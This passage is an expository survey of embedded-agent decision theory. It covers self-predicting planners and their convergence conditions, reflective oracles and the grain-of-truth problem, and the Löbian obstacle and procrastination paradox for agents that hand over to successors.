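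A k-step planner chooses k actions itself before it relies on the self-model:

Q_k(h, a) = sum over e of ρ(e | h, a) × [(1 − γ) r(e) + γ × max over a′ of Q_{k−1}(h, a, e, a′)].

This recursion ends after k steps, when the agent uses its prediction V, so it never has to run a copy of itself.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that the effective planning distance grows with experience. At first, the agent plans k steps ahead. Once its self-model has learned to predict this behaviour, V already reflects k steps of planning, so searching k steps extends the distance to about 2k. After the self-model learns to predict the new behaviour, the distance grows to about 3k, and so on.

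For example, an agent with k = 2 might play many rounds in a corridor, starting each at a random distance from a prize worth 1 at the end. Each step reduces its reward by 0.01, and standing still leaves the reward unchanged. Its self-model at first predicts that it will stand still. From one or two steps away, the agent predicts that it can reach the prize, so it walks. From farther away, it expects to lose 0.02 by taking two steps and then stop short of the prize, so it doesn't set out. After the self-model has learned that the agent walks from two steps away, the prize looks reachable from four. After the self-model learns from this new behavior, the prize looks reachable from six.

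A flexible enough self-model may also learn that the agent keeps improving and predict its future improvements. Meulemans and colleagues call an agent with this ability "self-learning aware".

The corridor example depends on the starting distances being random. If every round began six steps from the prize, the agent would never move, and its self-model would learn only that it stands still.

### What the convergence results require

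For a fixed k, Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agents come close to the best response to their own beliefs, under four conditions:

- The agent gives some weight to the true universe, which includes the agent itself. This is the "grain of truth" condition.
- It gives every possible history a positive probability, so that it can assess actions it never takes.
- Combine the agent's real policy with the surroundings that ρ predicts. For every history, ρ must give at least a fixed fraction of the probability this combination gives, and the combination must give at least a fixed fraction of the true probability.
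- The agent is sensible off-policy, as in the proof for Self-AIXI.

The first condition is hard to meet because an ideal planner is usually harder to compute than any of the hypotheses it considers. Wyeth and Hutter show what can go wrong with joint AIXI, an agent that predicts actions and percepts together but plans every step itself. In an environment that returns whichever bit the agent has just chosen, there are sequences of choices for which the probability its predictor assigns to the copied bit never settles near 1. Those sequences are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. Constructions that use oracles can satisfy the condition by placing an agent inside its own set of hypotheses.

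The theorem also guarantees that the agent's beliefs eventually become accurate only about the results of its actual behaviour, so they may stay wrong about actions it avoids. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any deterministic behaviour, however poor, is the best response to some set of beliefs that experience never contradicts.

If the agent's planning horizon k instead grows without limit and its calculation errors shrink to zero, only the first two conditions are needed. The agent then relies less and less on its self-model.

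### Sink or swim

Wyeth objects to the off-policy condition with an example credited to a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent on one island wants to reach another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. The best plan is to jump in and swim.

Suppose that staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0. A one-step planner chooses whether to jump, but its self-model predicts what it will do in the water. If the self-model gives swimming a probability p, the jump is worth

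p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

so the agent jumps only if p is above 0.5. At p = 0.6 it jumps. In the water it compares 1 with 0, swims, and learns that it swims. At p = 0.4 it stays, although it would certainly swim if it jumped.

More experience on land may not correct the mistake. Suppose the self-model contains two hypotheses that give the same probability to every action the agent takes on land. The hypothesis that the agent would swim in water has a weight of 0.4, and the hypothesis that it would sink has a weight of 0.6. Bayes' rule leaves these weights unchanged as long as the agent stays on land.

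Curiosity doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose the agent faces the choice again on each of N later days unless it drowns. With the same weights, and assuming it would use what it learned, jumping today is worth 0.4 × (1 + N) and staying every day is worth 0.5 × (1 + N), so staying is better for every N. If failing meant losing only one day, jumping would be worth 0.4 × (1 + N) + 0.6 × 0.5N, or 0.4 + 0.7N, and the agent would jump even if only one later day remained. Forced exploration would also reveal the truth, but Meulemans and colleagues warn that random exploration can permanently disable an agent in a world with real traps.

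The example violates the off-policy condition. Over a single day without discounting, optimal behaviour after a jump is worth 1 and predicted behaviour 0.4, so Δ is 0.6. After staying, nothing remains to decide, so Δ is 0. Because the agent stays, the condition requires 0.6 to be at most (1 + α) × 0, which is false for every α. Wyeth says that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion", because it presupposes knowledge that the agent will swim, even though the agent has never jumped.

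A preference for simple hypotheses might supply this knowledge. If the hypothesis that the agent behaves sensibly on land but sinks in water takes 3 extra bits to describe, it starts with one eighth the weight of its rival. Then p is 8/9, and the agent jumps. But the length of a description depends on the programming language used.

Meulemans and colleagues use this dependence to disprove the conjecture about Self-AIXI. They show that for every fixed k, there is a computable environment and a programming language for which a k-step planner never converges to the best response to its beliefs, even with a grain of truth. They choose the language so that the self-model assigns a probability close to 1 to the agent taking the action "up", even right after k steps of "down". They credit Wyeth's post with pointing out the failure at about the same time, though without a rigorous proof. The language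 is contrived, so the theorem doesn't show that planners with more natural starting weights fail, but it does mean that a designer has to check the off-policy condition for the particular weights in use.

A larger k only delays the step at which the planner has to rely on its self-model. A two-step planner solves the original example because it chooses the jump and the first stroke. But if the crossing takes k strokes, a k-step planner chooses the jump and the first k − 1 strokes, and has to rely on its self-model for the last one.

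### Is it enough to trust your own rule?

Wyeth tried to replace the off-policy condition with a clearer one. Under the proposed theorem, an agent acts almost optimally if it is nearly certain both of how its environment works and that it will keep choosing by its one-step rule. It would not need to assume that its later behaviour is good.

Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof needs accurate values for actions the agent doesn't take, but these values can be too low. Wyeth thinks a special kind of oracle might repair the argument, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

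The island example shows how the values can be too low. Suppose the rule selects staying, and the agent gives a weight of 0.99 to the hypothesis that it follows its rule and 0.01 to the hypothesis that it jumps and then sinks. To value a jump, the agent assumes that it has jumped. This rules out the first hypothesis, under which it would have stayed, so the jump looks worth 0. The agent therefore stays, as the first hypothesis predicted. The agent is almost certain that it follows its rule, and it is right, but it still gets 0.5 instead of 1.

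The result depends on whether the agent updates its self-model on actions it is merely considering. Without this update, it would value the jump at 0.99 and take it. Wyeth says that the Self-AIXI paper is inconsistent on this point but that the update seems to be intended.

### Actions the planner does not control

AIXI does not have this problem on the island, because it plans the jump and the swim together and assumes it will carry out both. The same assumption makes it fail when something interferes with its later actions, as in the forced-inaction problem. An agent with a self-model can learn to expect the interference.

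Wyeth discusses a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, an example suggested by Samuel Alexander. Radiation in some rooms can flip bits in the robot's memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would never learn to expect this and would keep returning to such a room, each time planning to behave properly.

Suppose a job in the room is worth 10 if the robot behaves and −20 if it misbehaves, which happens with probability 0.4. A safer job outside is worth 3. A planner that assumes it will stay in control values the job in the room at 10 and goes in, but the job's actual average value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A one-step planner with a self-model that has learned how often the robot misbehaves in the room values that job at −2 and takes the safer one.

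If the misbehaviour affects the robot's first action inside the room, a planner with k = 2 makes the same mistake as AIXI:

| Planner | Island | Radioactive room |
|---|---|---|
| Plans every step | jumps and swims | goes in |
| One step, then self-model | jumps only if p is above 0.5 | stays out once it has learned the risk |
| Two steps, then self-model | jumps and swims | goes in |

The choice of k therefore determines how many of its next actions the planner assumes it will control. If k grows without limit, the convergence proof no longer requires the off-policy condition, but the planner also loses its protection against corrupted actions.

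Wyeth derives a positive result for one-step planners when interference may replace the agent's chosen action with another. If every action always has at least some fixed chance of occurring, and the true situation is among the agent's hypotheses, the agent learns the correct value of each action, allowing for interference with later ones. It then chooses almost optimally whenever it is in control. The fixed chance matters because it makes the agent experience actions it would otherwise avoid. On the island, an occasional gust of wind that blew the agent into the water would be enough to show it that it swims.

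This method does not correct every fault. If a crossed wire always swaps left and right, an agent that wants to go left selects left and goes right. Its values describe the actions that actually occur, and it has no separate record of what it intended. Wyeth considers this acceptable because the agent still correctly identifies which action it wants to happen. An earlier design by Wyeth and Hutter handles the swap by recalculating at each step what the agent had meant to do.

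A designer can also start the agent with high trust in its own control and let evidence revise it. Suppose the robot starts with odds of 99 to 1 that it misbehaves in the room 1% of the time rather than 40%. Each misbehaviour multiplies these odds by 0.01/0.4, so after two in a row the odds are about 16 to 1 in favour of the 40% rate. On the island, an agent that starts out 99% sure it will swim once in the water jumps in on the first day, and can then observe that it does swim.

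## Solving for a prediction that stays true

A self-model learns to predict the planner's behaviour from its past behaviour. A planner can also treat the prediction as the unknown in an equation and solve for it. The solution is a fixed point, a prediction of the planner's behaviour that remains true when the planner acts on it.

### The two-roads game as an equation

Let p be the probability that the other copy goes left. A planner that knows p expects 1 − p from going left and p from going right. So it goes left if p is below 1/2 and right if p is above 1/2. Since the copies run the same code, p must also be the probability that the planner itself goes left.

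No deterministic prediction satisfies this condition. If the planner predicts left for certain (p = 1), it goes right, and if it predicts right for certain (p = 0), it goes left. Every other p except 1/2 also fails. At 1/2 both roads are worth 0.5, so going left half the time is as good as any other choice, and the prediction holds. Two copies that draw separately then score 0.5 on average, as predicted.

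With a bonus of 0.1 for going left, the roads are equally good when 1 − p + 0.1 = p, so the fixed point moves to p = 0.55. Each road is then worth 0.55.

At the fixed point the planner is indifferent, so something other than its preferences must make it go left 55% of the time rather than always. The equation doesn't specify what that is.

### What a reflective oracle answers

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) get the odds from an oracle. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers one type of question for any program that consults it, even if no program could work out the answers.

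In this case the programs may flip coins and consult the oracle. A query consists of a program M, which is certain to finish and output 0 or 1, and a fraction p. It stands for the question "Is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than p?" M may consult the same oracle while it runs, even about itself. The oracle is reflective if, for every such query, it

- answers 1 (yes) whenever the probability is greater than p,
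- answers 0 (no) whenever the probability is less than p, and
- gives either answer, with any odds, when the probability is exactly p.

Every answer is a fresh random draw, so two identical queries at the threshold may get different answers.

The last rule prevents a version of the liar paradox. Suppose M queries the oracle about itself with p = 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 1/2, M would output 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle would always have to answer 1, and q would be 1. If q were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer 0, and q would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be 1/2, which means the oracle answers 0 or 1 at random with equal probability.

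The oracle's random answers at the threshold remove little information. A program can still estimate the probability that M outputs 1 by binary search. It starts at p = 1/2 and halves the remaining range with each query, so ten queries locate the probability to within about 0.001. But the program cannot establish that the probability is exactly 1/2, which it would need to know to contradict the oracle.

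The definition also covers programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never finishes. The oracle picks some value between 0.3 and 0.5 and answers as though the program output 1 with that probability.

### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof treats the whole oracle as one fixed point. Imagine an infinitely long table that lists, for every query, the probability that the oracle answers 1, and for every program, the probability that it outputs 1. Most such tables contradict themselves. For each table, Fallenstein and colleagues define a set of corrected tables:

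- For a query (M, p), the corrected entry is 1 if the old table puts M's probability above p, and 0 if it puts it below p. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 will do.
- For a program, the corrected entry follows from its first step. If the program flips a coin or consults the oracle, the entry is the average of the old entries for the two ways it may continue, weighted by their probabilities. If it halts, the entry is its output.

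A table that belongs to its own set of corrections describes a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists. The theorem requires each set of corrections to be non-empty, closed and convex, where convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members. It also requires that if a sequence of tables converges, and a sequence made up of one correction of each table converges too, the second limit is a correction of the first.

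The proof relies on random answers to make the set of permitted entries convex. If the oracle had to answer 0 or 1 for certain at the threshold, the set would contain only those two values and would not be convex. In the two-roads game, for example, a graph of the planner's probability of going left against the prediction p stays at 1 up to p = 1/2 and at 0 beyond it, so it jumps over the diagonal on which behaviour equals prediction. Allowing every mixture at p = 1/2 adds a vertical line that joins the two halves and crosses the diagonal at 1/2.

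### An agent inside the world it evaluates

An agent with a reflective oracle can choose between two actions without running any copy of its own deliberation. Let `world(a)` be a program that returns the agent's score, between 0 and 1, if it takes action a. This program may contain other agents, including copies. In the two-roads game the agent is

```
compare():
    gain = world(left) - world(right)
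    return 1 with probability (gain + 1) / 2

agent():
    if oracle(compare, 1/2) = 1: go left
    otherwise: go right
```

If left has the higher expected score, the average gain is positive and `compare` returns 1 with probability above 1/2. The oracle then answers 1 and the agent goes left. If right is better, the oracle answers 0. With more than two actions, the agent compares the best one so far with the next.

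`compare` runs `world`, `world` runs the copy's `agent`, and `agent` refers back to `compare`. Kleene's theorem allows programs to refer to each other in this way. These references don't cause a loop when the code runs, because `agent` only passes the text of `compare` to the oracle in a single query and then stops.

In the two-roads game, suppose the copy goes left with probability p. The average gain is (1 − p) − p, so `compare` returns 1 with probability 1 − p. This is the liar paradox again, so the oracle has to answer by flipping a fair coin. Its randomness sets the probability of taking each road, which the planner's preferences don't determine.

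When several such agents meet, they play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. This happens because each agent gives an action a positive probability only if no other action does better against what the others really do. Fallenstein and colleagues also prove the converse, that for every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. Opponents in this setup are part of the world program, whereas classical game theory has to list the players separately from the world.

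Exact copies submit the same query, so they always have the same odds. If the two programs contain player numbers, their queries differ, and an oracle may make player 1 always go left and player 2 always go right, in which case both score 1.

The comparison varies the agent's own action but holds its copy's action fixed, even though the same code produces both. Agents of this type therefore defect in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

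### When adding the agent changes the agent

These agents know each other's programs, but an agent that has to learn how others behave starts with a set of hypotheses about their policies. In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium if each responds optimally to beliefs that contain a grain of truth, meaning they give some probability to the policies the others actually follow. But those policies are also optimal responses to beliefs of the same kind, so the set of hypotheses has to include them. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about which policies in the set the others follow.

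*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) begins with a small set of policies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy cooperates until some step t, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One further policy never defects first. An agent that expects its opponent to follow one of these policies should cooperate until the opponent seems about to defect, then defect first and keep defecting. This response is also in the set, whatever probabilities the agent initially assigned to the policies.

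Adding tit for tat, which repeats the opponent's last move, breaks the set. Suppose the payoffs are the earlier 5, 3, 1 and 0, both players defected in the last round, and the agent cares about this round and the next 20. It gives a weight of 0.1 to tit for tat and 0.9 to permanent defection. If it always defects, it gets 21. Suppose it instead cooperates for two rounds and continues only if the opponent has started to cooperate. Against tit for tat it gets 0 and then 3 in each of 20 rounds. Against a permanent defector it gets 0 twice and then 1 in each of 19 rounds. The average is

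0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 19 = 23.1,

so the agent should test its opponent by cooperating after a defection. No policy in the set does this. A designer can add the testing policy, but agents that consider it possible may have yet another best response.

The same difficulty arises with much larger sets, such as the computable hypotheses of Solomonoff induction, which don't include Solomonoff induction itself. Giving all the programs an ordinary oracle, with deterministic answers, doesn't fix this. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that the best predictor of programs that use such an oracle needs more than the oracle can supply, and that a stronger oracle leads to the same problem.

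### A set that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues solve the problem by fixing one reflective oracle and taking every program that can flip coins and query it. Some of these programs may never finish, and the oracle fills in their missing probabilities. The resulting set includes all computable policies and environments.

The class also includes a predictor that gives every member at least its share of the weight. Bayes' rule requires this predictor to divide by the probability it gave to the history so far, so it needs its own earlier forecasts. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write the predictor as a program that obtains its own code through Kleene's theorem. The program finds those forecasts by binary search with the oracle, without ever simulating itself.

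Finally, the set includes an optimal policy for each of its environments. The agent estimates the value of each action and uses the oracle to compare them, as `agent` does above. When two actions tie, the oracle's answer may be random. An agent's best response to its beliefs about the set is therefore also in the set, and the agent can give weight to worlds that contain other agents as powerful as itself.

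Earlier impossibility theorems seemed to rule this out. One of them, by Nachbar, assumes that for every random policy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic policy that only takes actions to which the random policy gives at least some fixed probability. The reflective set violates this assumption because it contains a policy that, at step t, consults the oracle about the t-th program in a list of all programs and takes the less likely action. Every deterministic policy in the set appears somewhere in the list, and at the step matching its position, this contrary policy takes the opposite action.

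Foster and Young proved another such theorem by adding a small random real number to each payoff. Exact ties then almost never occur, so agents that randomise only at ties become predictable and exploitable. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the reflective set is countable, so it cannot include arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also adjust the probabilities it assigns to programs that never finish so that two actions tie exactly.

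A grain of truth is not always enough for good play. Leike and colleagues consider two agents that repeatedly choose heads or tails without knowing the game. Agent 1 wins when they match, and agent 2 wins when they differ. Agent 1 keeps playing heads, heads, tails, while agent 2 always plays heads, so agent 1 wins 2/3 of the rounds and agent 2 wins 1/3. Each could do better, but each may start with a strong belief that any departure from its routine means zero reward forever. They then never depart from their routines, so they never learn that this belief is false.

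Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and draws again. If all the agents do this, the probability that a given agent is within any given small margin of its best response approaches 1, even if none of them knows the game at the start.

The 2016 paper relied on Kalai and Lehrer's theorem for known repeated games without fully proving that the theorem's conditions held. Wyeth and colleagues prove that they do, so agents that simply respond optimally to their beliefs also converge in these games. They also show that a version of Self-AIXI belongs to its own set of hypotheses about itself. This satisfies one of the two assumptions behind Self-AIXI's convergence but leaves open whether the off-policy condition holds.

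### An oracle for one predictor

The way a reflective oracle handles programs that never finish is somewhat arbitrary. Suppose a predictor gives equal weight to two programs, one that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and one that runs forever. The oracle may treat the second program as outputting 1 with any probability, so the average probability of a 1 may be anything from 0.4 to 0.9.

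Meulemans and colleagues propose a reflective universal inductor, which leaves the missing probability unassigned. In the example, it gives 0.4 to a 1, 0.1 to a 0, and the remaining 0.5 to neither. Its oracle answers questions about one predictor, of the form "Does the predictor give bit b a probability above p after history h?" The predictor is a weighted average over all programs that consult this oracle, so the definition is again circular, but they prove that a consistent solution exists. To predict agents that are predicting it, an agent consults this solution instead of working through the levels one by one.

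This design has two limitations. The oracle describes a single predictor, so all agents must start with the same weights, whereas a reflective oracle allows each agent its own. Each program must also set a limit on its queries for each bit before producing that bit. An agent can therefore plan only approximately and a limited number of steps ahead, though it may extend its horizon and reduce its error over time. With a reflective oracle, an agent can plan over an infinite horizon.

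### What "limit-computable" promises

Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. A quantity is limit-computable if a program can print an endless series of guesses that converge to the true value. The program need not show how close the current guess is.

Whether a given program P ever halts is limit-computable in this sense. A second program can guess "no", run P, and switch to "yes" if P halts. The guess changes at most once and ends up correct, but as long as it is "no", you can't tell whether it is final. The number π is much easier to handle, because a program can compute it to any accuracy you specify in advance.

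The search for a reflective oracle works through a numbered list of all queries. At stage k, it assigns each of the first k queries a probability that is a multiple of 1/2^k, runs the programs in those queries for k steps, and checks for contradictions. If it finds none, it moves to stage k + 1, keeping its earlier answers except for small refinements. If no extension works, it backtracks. Every answer eventually settles because each stage has finitely many options and a consistent oracle exists.

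The search can keep a wrong answer for a long time. For example, a program might idle for a million steps and then output the opposite of the oracle's answer about it. Before stage one million, the program has produced no output, so the search may keep the answer 1 for this query, although the only consistent answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Other programs idle for longer, and no computable formula gives, for every query, a stage by which the answer is final. An agent that acts on the current guesses therefore has no guarantee of how accurate they are.

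The result also applies only to some reflective oracles. Wyeth and colleagues point out that others are not limit-computable, because for every probability distribution over sequences, however uncomputable, there is a reflective oracle that lets programs compute it.

### Which fixed point?

The two-roads game has one fixed point for exact copies, but many games have several. In the earlier game where copies score 5 if they meet on the right, 1 if they meet on the left and 0 if they miss each other, the predictions "always right" and "always left" both stay true when the copies act on them. So does the prediction that each copy goes left with probability 5/6, because both roads are then worth 5/6. A reflective oracle may select any of the three, giving each copy an expected score of 5, 1 or 5/6.

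Sharing an oracle ensures that the agents reach the same fixed point. If one agent's oracle predicted that everybody goes left and the other's predicted that everybody goes right, the agents would miss each other and both predictions would be false. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a common oracle critical and find it hard to justify for separate agents. They consider it more natural for a single agent that predicts itself, and perhaps for members of one culture or parts of one mind.

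A designer could settle the choice by fixing the order in which the search above tries its options. All agents that complete the search would then find the same oracle, but the procedure doesn't favour the outcome worth 5 over the one worth 1. Fixing the weights of a reflective universal inductor might also settle it, but Meulemans and colleagues don't know whether the weights determine a unique inductor. Wyeth and colleagues likewise leave open whether reflective oracles are the only natural solution to the grain-of-truth problem. Agents that learn from play may also reach an equilibrium through their shared history, but which one still depends on their starting beliefs and the oracle.

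### The cost of the oracle

A planner that consults an oracle leaves the hardest part of its work to the oracle. *Reflective Oracles* acknowledges that real agents have limited resources and presents the perfect reasoner as a first approximation. Studying it can help show which difficulties come from limited computation and which come from the reasoner being part of the world. Coin flips alone can't replace the oracle. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) notes that reflective oracles change the model of computation, and that ordinary randomisation does not make exact universal prediction possible.

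A planner can solve small problems without an oracle, as in the two-roads game, which requires solving only one linear equation. More generally, suppose a planner needs answers to n queries, and the program in each query consults the oracle at most B times, only about those same n queries. Fallenstein and colleagues turn the queries into an ordinary game with n × (2B + 1) players, each with two actions, and read the answers off any Nash equilibrium. The two-roads query, whose program consults the oracle once for each road, becomes a game with five players. A hundred queries with up to ten consultations each become a game with 2,100 players, and no known method finds equilibria quickly in all games of that size.

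Meulemans and colleagues suggest that a neural network trained on records of agents predicting each other could replace the oracle, since it returns a forecast without running nested simulations. The forecast may be wrong, but they add that reasoning explicitly through a few levels may improve it, because the extra computation brings an imperfect predictor closer to the answer its evidence already supports.

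### Predicting a stronger agent

The solutions to the grain-of-truth problem cover agents of equal power. Every agent consults the same oracle, so the theory does not explain how a planner without an oracle could predict an agent with one, or how a small planner could predict a larger version of itself.

A partial reply is that a predictor can learn some regularities in behaviour it cannot fully predict. Kusum considers a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits may come from any source, including an uncomputable one. The standard Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn this rule, but a predictor with a reflective oracle learns it. To prove this, Kusum constructs a rival that follows the rule on even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts on odd ones. The rival is a program with access to the same oracle, so it is one of the predictor's hypotheses.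 If the rule takes K bits to state, the predictor's total loss exceeds the rival's by at most K + C bits, where C is a constant. Each time the predictor gives a correct even bit a probability below 1/2, it loses more than one bit, so this happens fewer than K + C times.

The rule may also give only a range of probabilities. Suppose a record covers many chess games. For each game, it lists an opening position, chosen in any way, and then whether a much stronger program won from it. If the program always has at least a 90% chance of winning, the predictor learns to expect this even though it can't work out the winning moves. On average, its forecasts of a win fall below 80% at most about 35 × (K + C) times over the whole record.

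The predictor in these proofs still uses an oracle that no real machine has. The results are also useful to a planner only when its decision depends on something as simple as who wins. In the two-roads game, a planner facing a stronger opponent needs to predict one particular choice, and expecting the opponent to do well does not tell it which road to take.

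## Proving what a later self or copy will do

A planner can prove something about an inner copy's behaviour without running the copy. Similarly, if a chess program checks each move against the rules before playing it, you can read its code and prove that it will never make an illegal move, even if it plays so much better than you that you can't work out its every move in advance.

Proof is most useful for reasoning about a later self, which will have observed things the planner has not and may have a better program, so the planner can't compute now what it will do. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport use the name "Vingean Principle" for the requirement that a theory of trust between agents allow for this ignorance. They credit the principle to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, whose *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) models agents that approve the construction of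 very similar agents.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a default action and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent doesn't trust this component, so each suggestion must come with a proof that it is at least as good as the default. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, the agent never does worse than the default.

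Suppose the agent considers handing over to a later self with the same design but a cleverer suggester. Let φ(a) be the statement that action a is at least as good as the later self's default. The agent would like to argue as follows:

1. The later self will take either its default or an action a for which it has a proof of φ(a).
2. If the later self has a proof of φ(a), then φ(a) is true.
3. The later self will therefore do at least as well as its default.
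4. Its default is at least as good as mine, so handing over is too.

The agent can confirm the first claim by reading the later self's code. Suppose it can also prove that the new default is as good as the old one. The hard part is proving that whatever the later self proves is true. If the agent knew which action the later self would take, it could check only the proof for that action. Since it doesn't know, it has to trust the later self's whole proof system, at least for statements of this kind.

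### Löb's theorem

Let T be a proof system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Write □φ for "T proves φ". Proofs can be encoded as numbers, so □φ is itself a statement about numbers, and T can prove things about its own proofs. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In other words, T can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ anyway.

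The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself, much as Kleene's theorem gives a program access to its own code. T proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ, which reads "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves each of these lines:

- □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), because a proof of ψ can be extended to a proof of the equivalent statement.
- □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), because proofs of an implication and of its premise combine into a proof of its conclusion.
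- □ψ → □φ, because if ψ has a proof, T can verify that proof, which gives □□ψ.
- □ψ → φ, by the assumption that □φ → φ.
- ψ, because ψ is equivalent to the line above.
- □ψ, because T has just proved ψ.
- φ, because T has proved both □ψ → φ and □ψ.

If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ is equivalent to the statement that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

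### Why an agent cannot trust its equal

To trust a later self that uses the same proof system T, the agent must prove □φ(a) → φ(a) in T for every action a. Here φ(a) means that a is at least as good as the later self's default, and □φ(a) means that T proves φ(a). By Löb's theorem, T then proves φ(a) for every a, including harmful actions such as setting fire to the building. If T proves □ψ → ψ for every statement ψ, it is inconsistent and proves everything.

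A system that proves only true statements therefore can't establish the trust this argument requires. The agent can't use the argument to justify the handover, even if the handover is safe, so it keeps to its default. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle.

The Gödel machine, a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, has the same problem. It rewrites its own code whenever it proves that the rewrite is better than keeping its current code. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine can't prove its own proof system consistent. An inconsistent system could approve any action, including, by luck, the best one. The machine can't rule out that keeping its current code would lead to the best action in this way, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

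### Trust that runs out

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Let T0 be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T1 be T0 plus axioms stating that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 be T1 plus the same axioms about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can justify handing over to one that uses T6, which can hand over to one that uses T5. After seven handovers, the agent uses T0 and can't justify another handover this way.

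The index falls with every successor, like the number that guarantees a planner halts. This gives each agent a basis for trusting its successor, but it also limits how many successors there can be. An agent that started at T1000 and rewrote itself once a second would run out in under 17 minutes. Each successor may be cleverer than its parent, but it has to reason from weaker axioms. Fallenstein and Soares find this solution unsatisfactory.

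### The procrastination paradox

Assuming that an equal successor is trustworthy creates a different problem. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants someone to press a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or leave it to its next self, which will be in the same situation. The agent reasons that its next self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later, so it concludes that it can wait. Every later self reasons the same way, and none of them presses the button.

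Pressing is worth 1, and waiting is worth whatever the next self achieves. If pressing is the default and the agent trusts its next self to do at least as well, waiting is also worth 1. Each self's estimate matches its successor's, but the agent actually gets 0.

Each self's only reason for waiting is a claim about the next self, so the reasoning has no base case. If the button stops working after step 10, the self at step 10 can't rely on a successor, so it presses. The self at step 9 can prove this directly from the code, without any general trust, and the same reasoning extends back to step 1. Without a deadline, the reasons go on forever, like the naive planner's calls in the two-roads game. Unlike that planner, the trusting agent returns an answer at every step, but the answer is wrong.

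Declining trust also gives the recursion a base case. If an agent that waits hands over to one with the next weaker system, an agent that starts with T7 can justify waiting, and so can its successors down to T1. The agent with T0 can't, so it presses the button at the eighth step.

An agent that uses ZFC throughout can't prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button at once. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox, and they warn that a solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. They report that almost the same paradox affects a system by Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities instead of formal proofs.

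### Partial solutions and what they cost

Fallenstein and Soares describe an infinite sequence of proof systems in which each system can prove that the next system's theorems of a certain form are true. Each successor uses the next system in the sequence, so the number of handovers has no limit. The theorems must have the form "for every time t, such-and-such holds", where a program can check each t separately. "The agent has not destroyed the world by time t" qualifies if the environment is computable, but "Somebody presses the button at some time" does not, because no finite check could refute it.

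Comparisons between plans can take this form if rewards are discounted. Plan A earns at least as much in total as plan B if, for every pair of times t and u, what A has earned by t plus the most it could still earn after t is at least what B has earned by u. Checking each pair takes only a finite calculation.

The post *Vingean Reflection* lists two other designs, the consistency waterfall and model polymorphism, that avoid both the obstacle and the paradox. An earlier design, Marcello's Waterfall, avoided the obstacle, but its agents put off their goals forever. An agent built on either waterfall design can trust an endless line of successors but not an exact copy of itself, so it has to modify itself at every step. An agent built on model polymorphism can trust an exact copy, but only for some of its goals and only about future decisions.

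The post gives an example of what is still missing. An agent faces a hard decision and sees a copy of itself, in the same situation, choose an action. The agent can prove that its copy takes only provably safe actions, so it could save time by imitating the copy, but none of the designs allows this. A commenter thinks they shouldn't, because somebody could then tell the agent that it is about to take some action, and the agent would infer that the action is safe and take it. The commenter wants some version of the agent to have checked each decision. The post's author replied by adding a condition that again requires a base case: the copy must have decided for itself, or any chain of imitation must end with a copy that did.

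Trusting one's past self is also difficult. Suppose an agent proves a theorem φ, writes it in a notebook and reads it a week later. The agent can infer that it once had a proof, but by Löb's theorem it can't generally infer φ from this. The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested that the agent should act on "φ has a proof", or on "it is provable that φ has a proof", as it would act on φ. This solves the notebook problem but not the original obstacle.

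Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid this problem more easily, because Löb's theorem does not directly apply to them. Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent does not want to rewrite its later choices, even though it knows only the rule that will produce them. One assumption is that the agent values a later choice at least as highly as it would if it had already worked out the best one. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and consider the assumption too strong. They also limit each rewrite to changing the response to a single observation.

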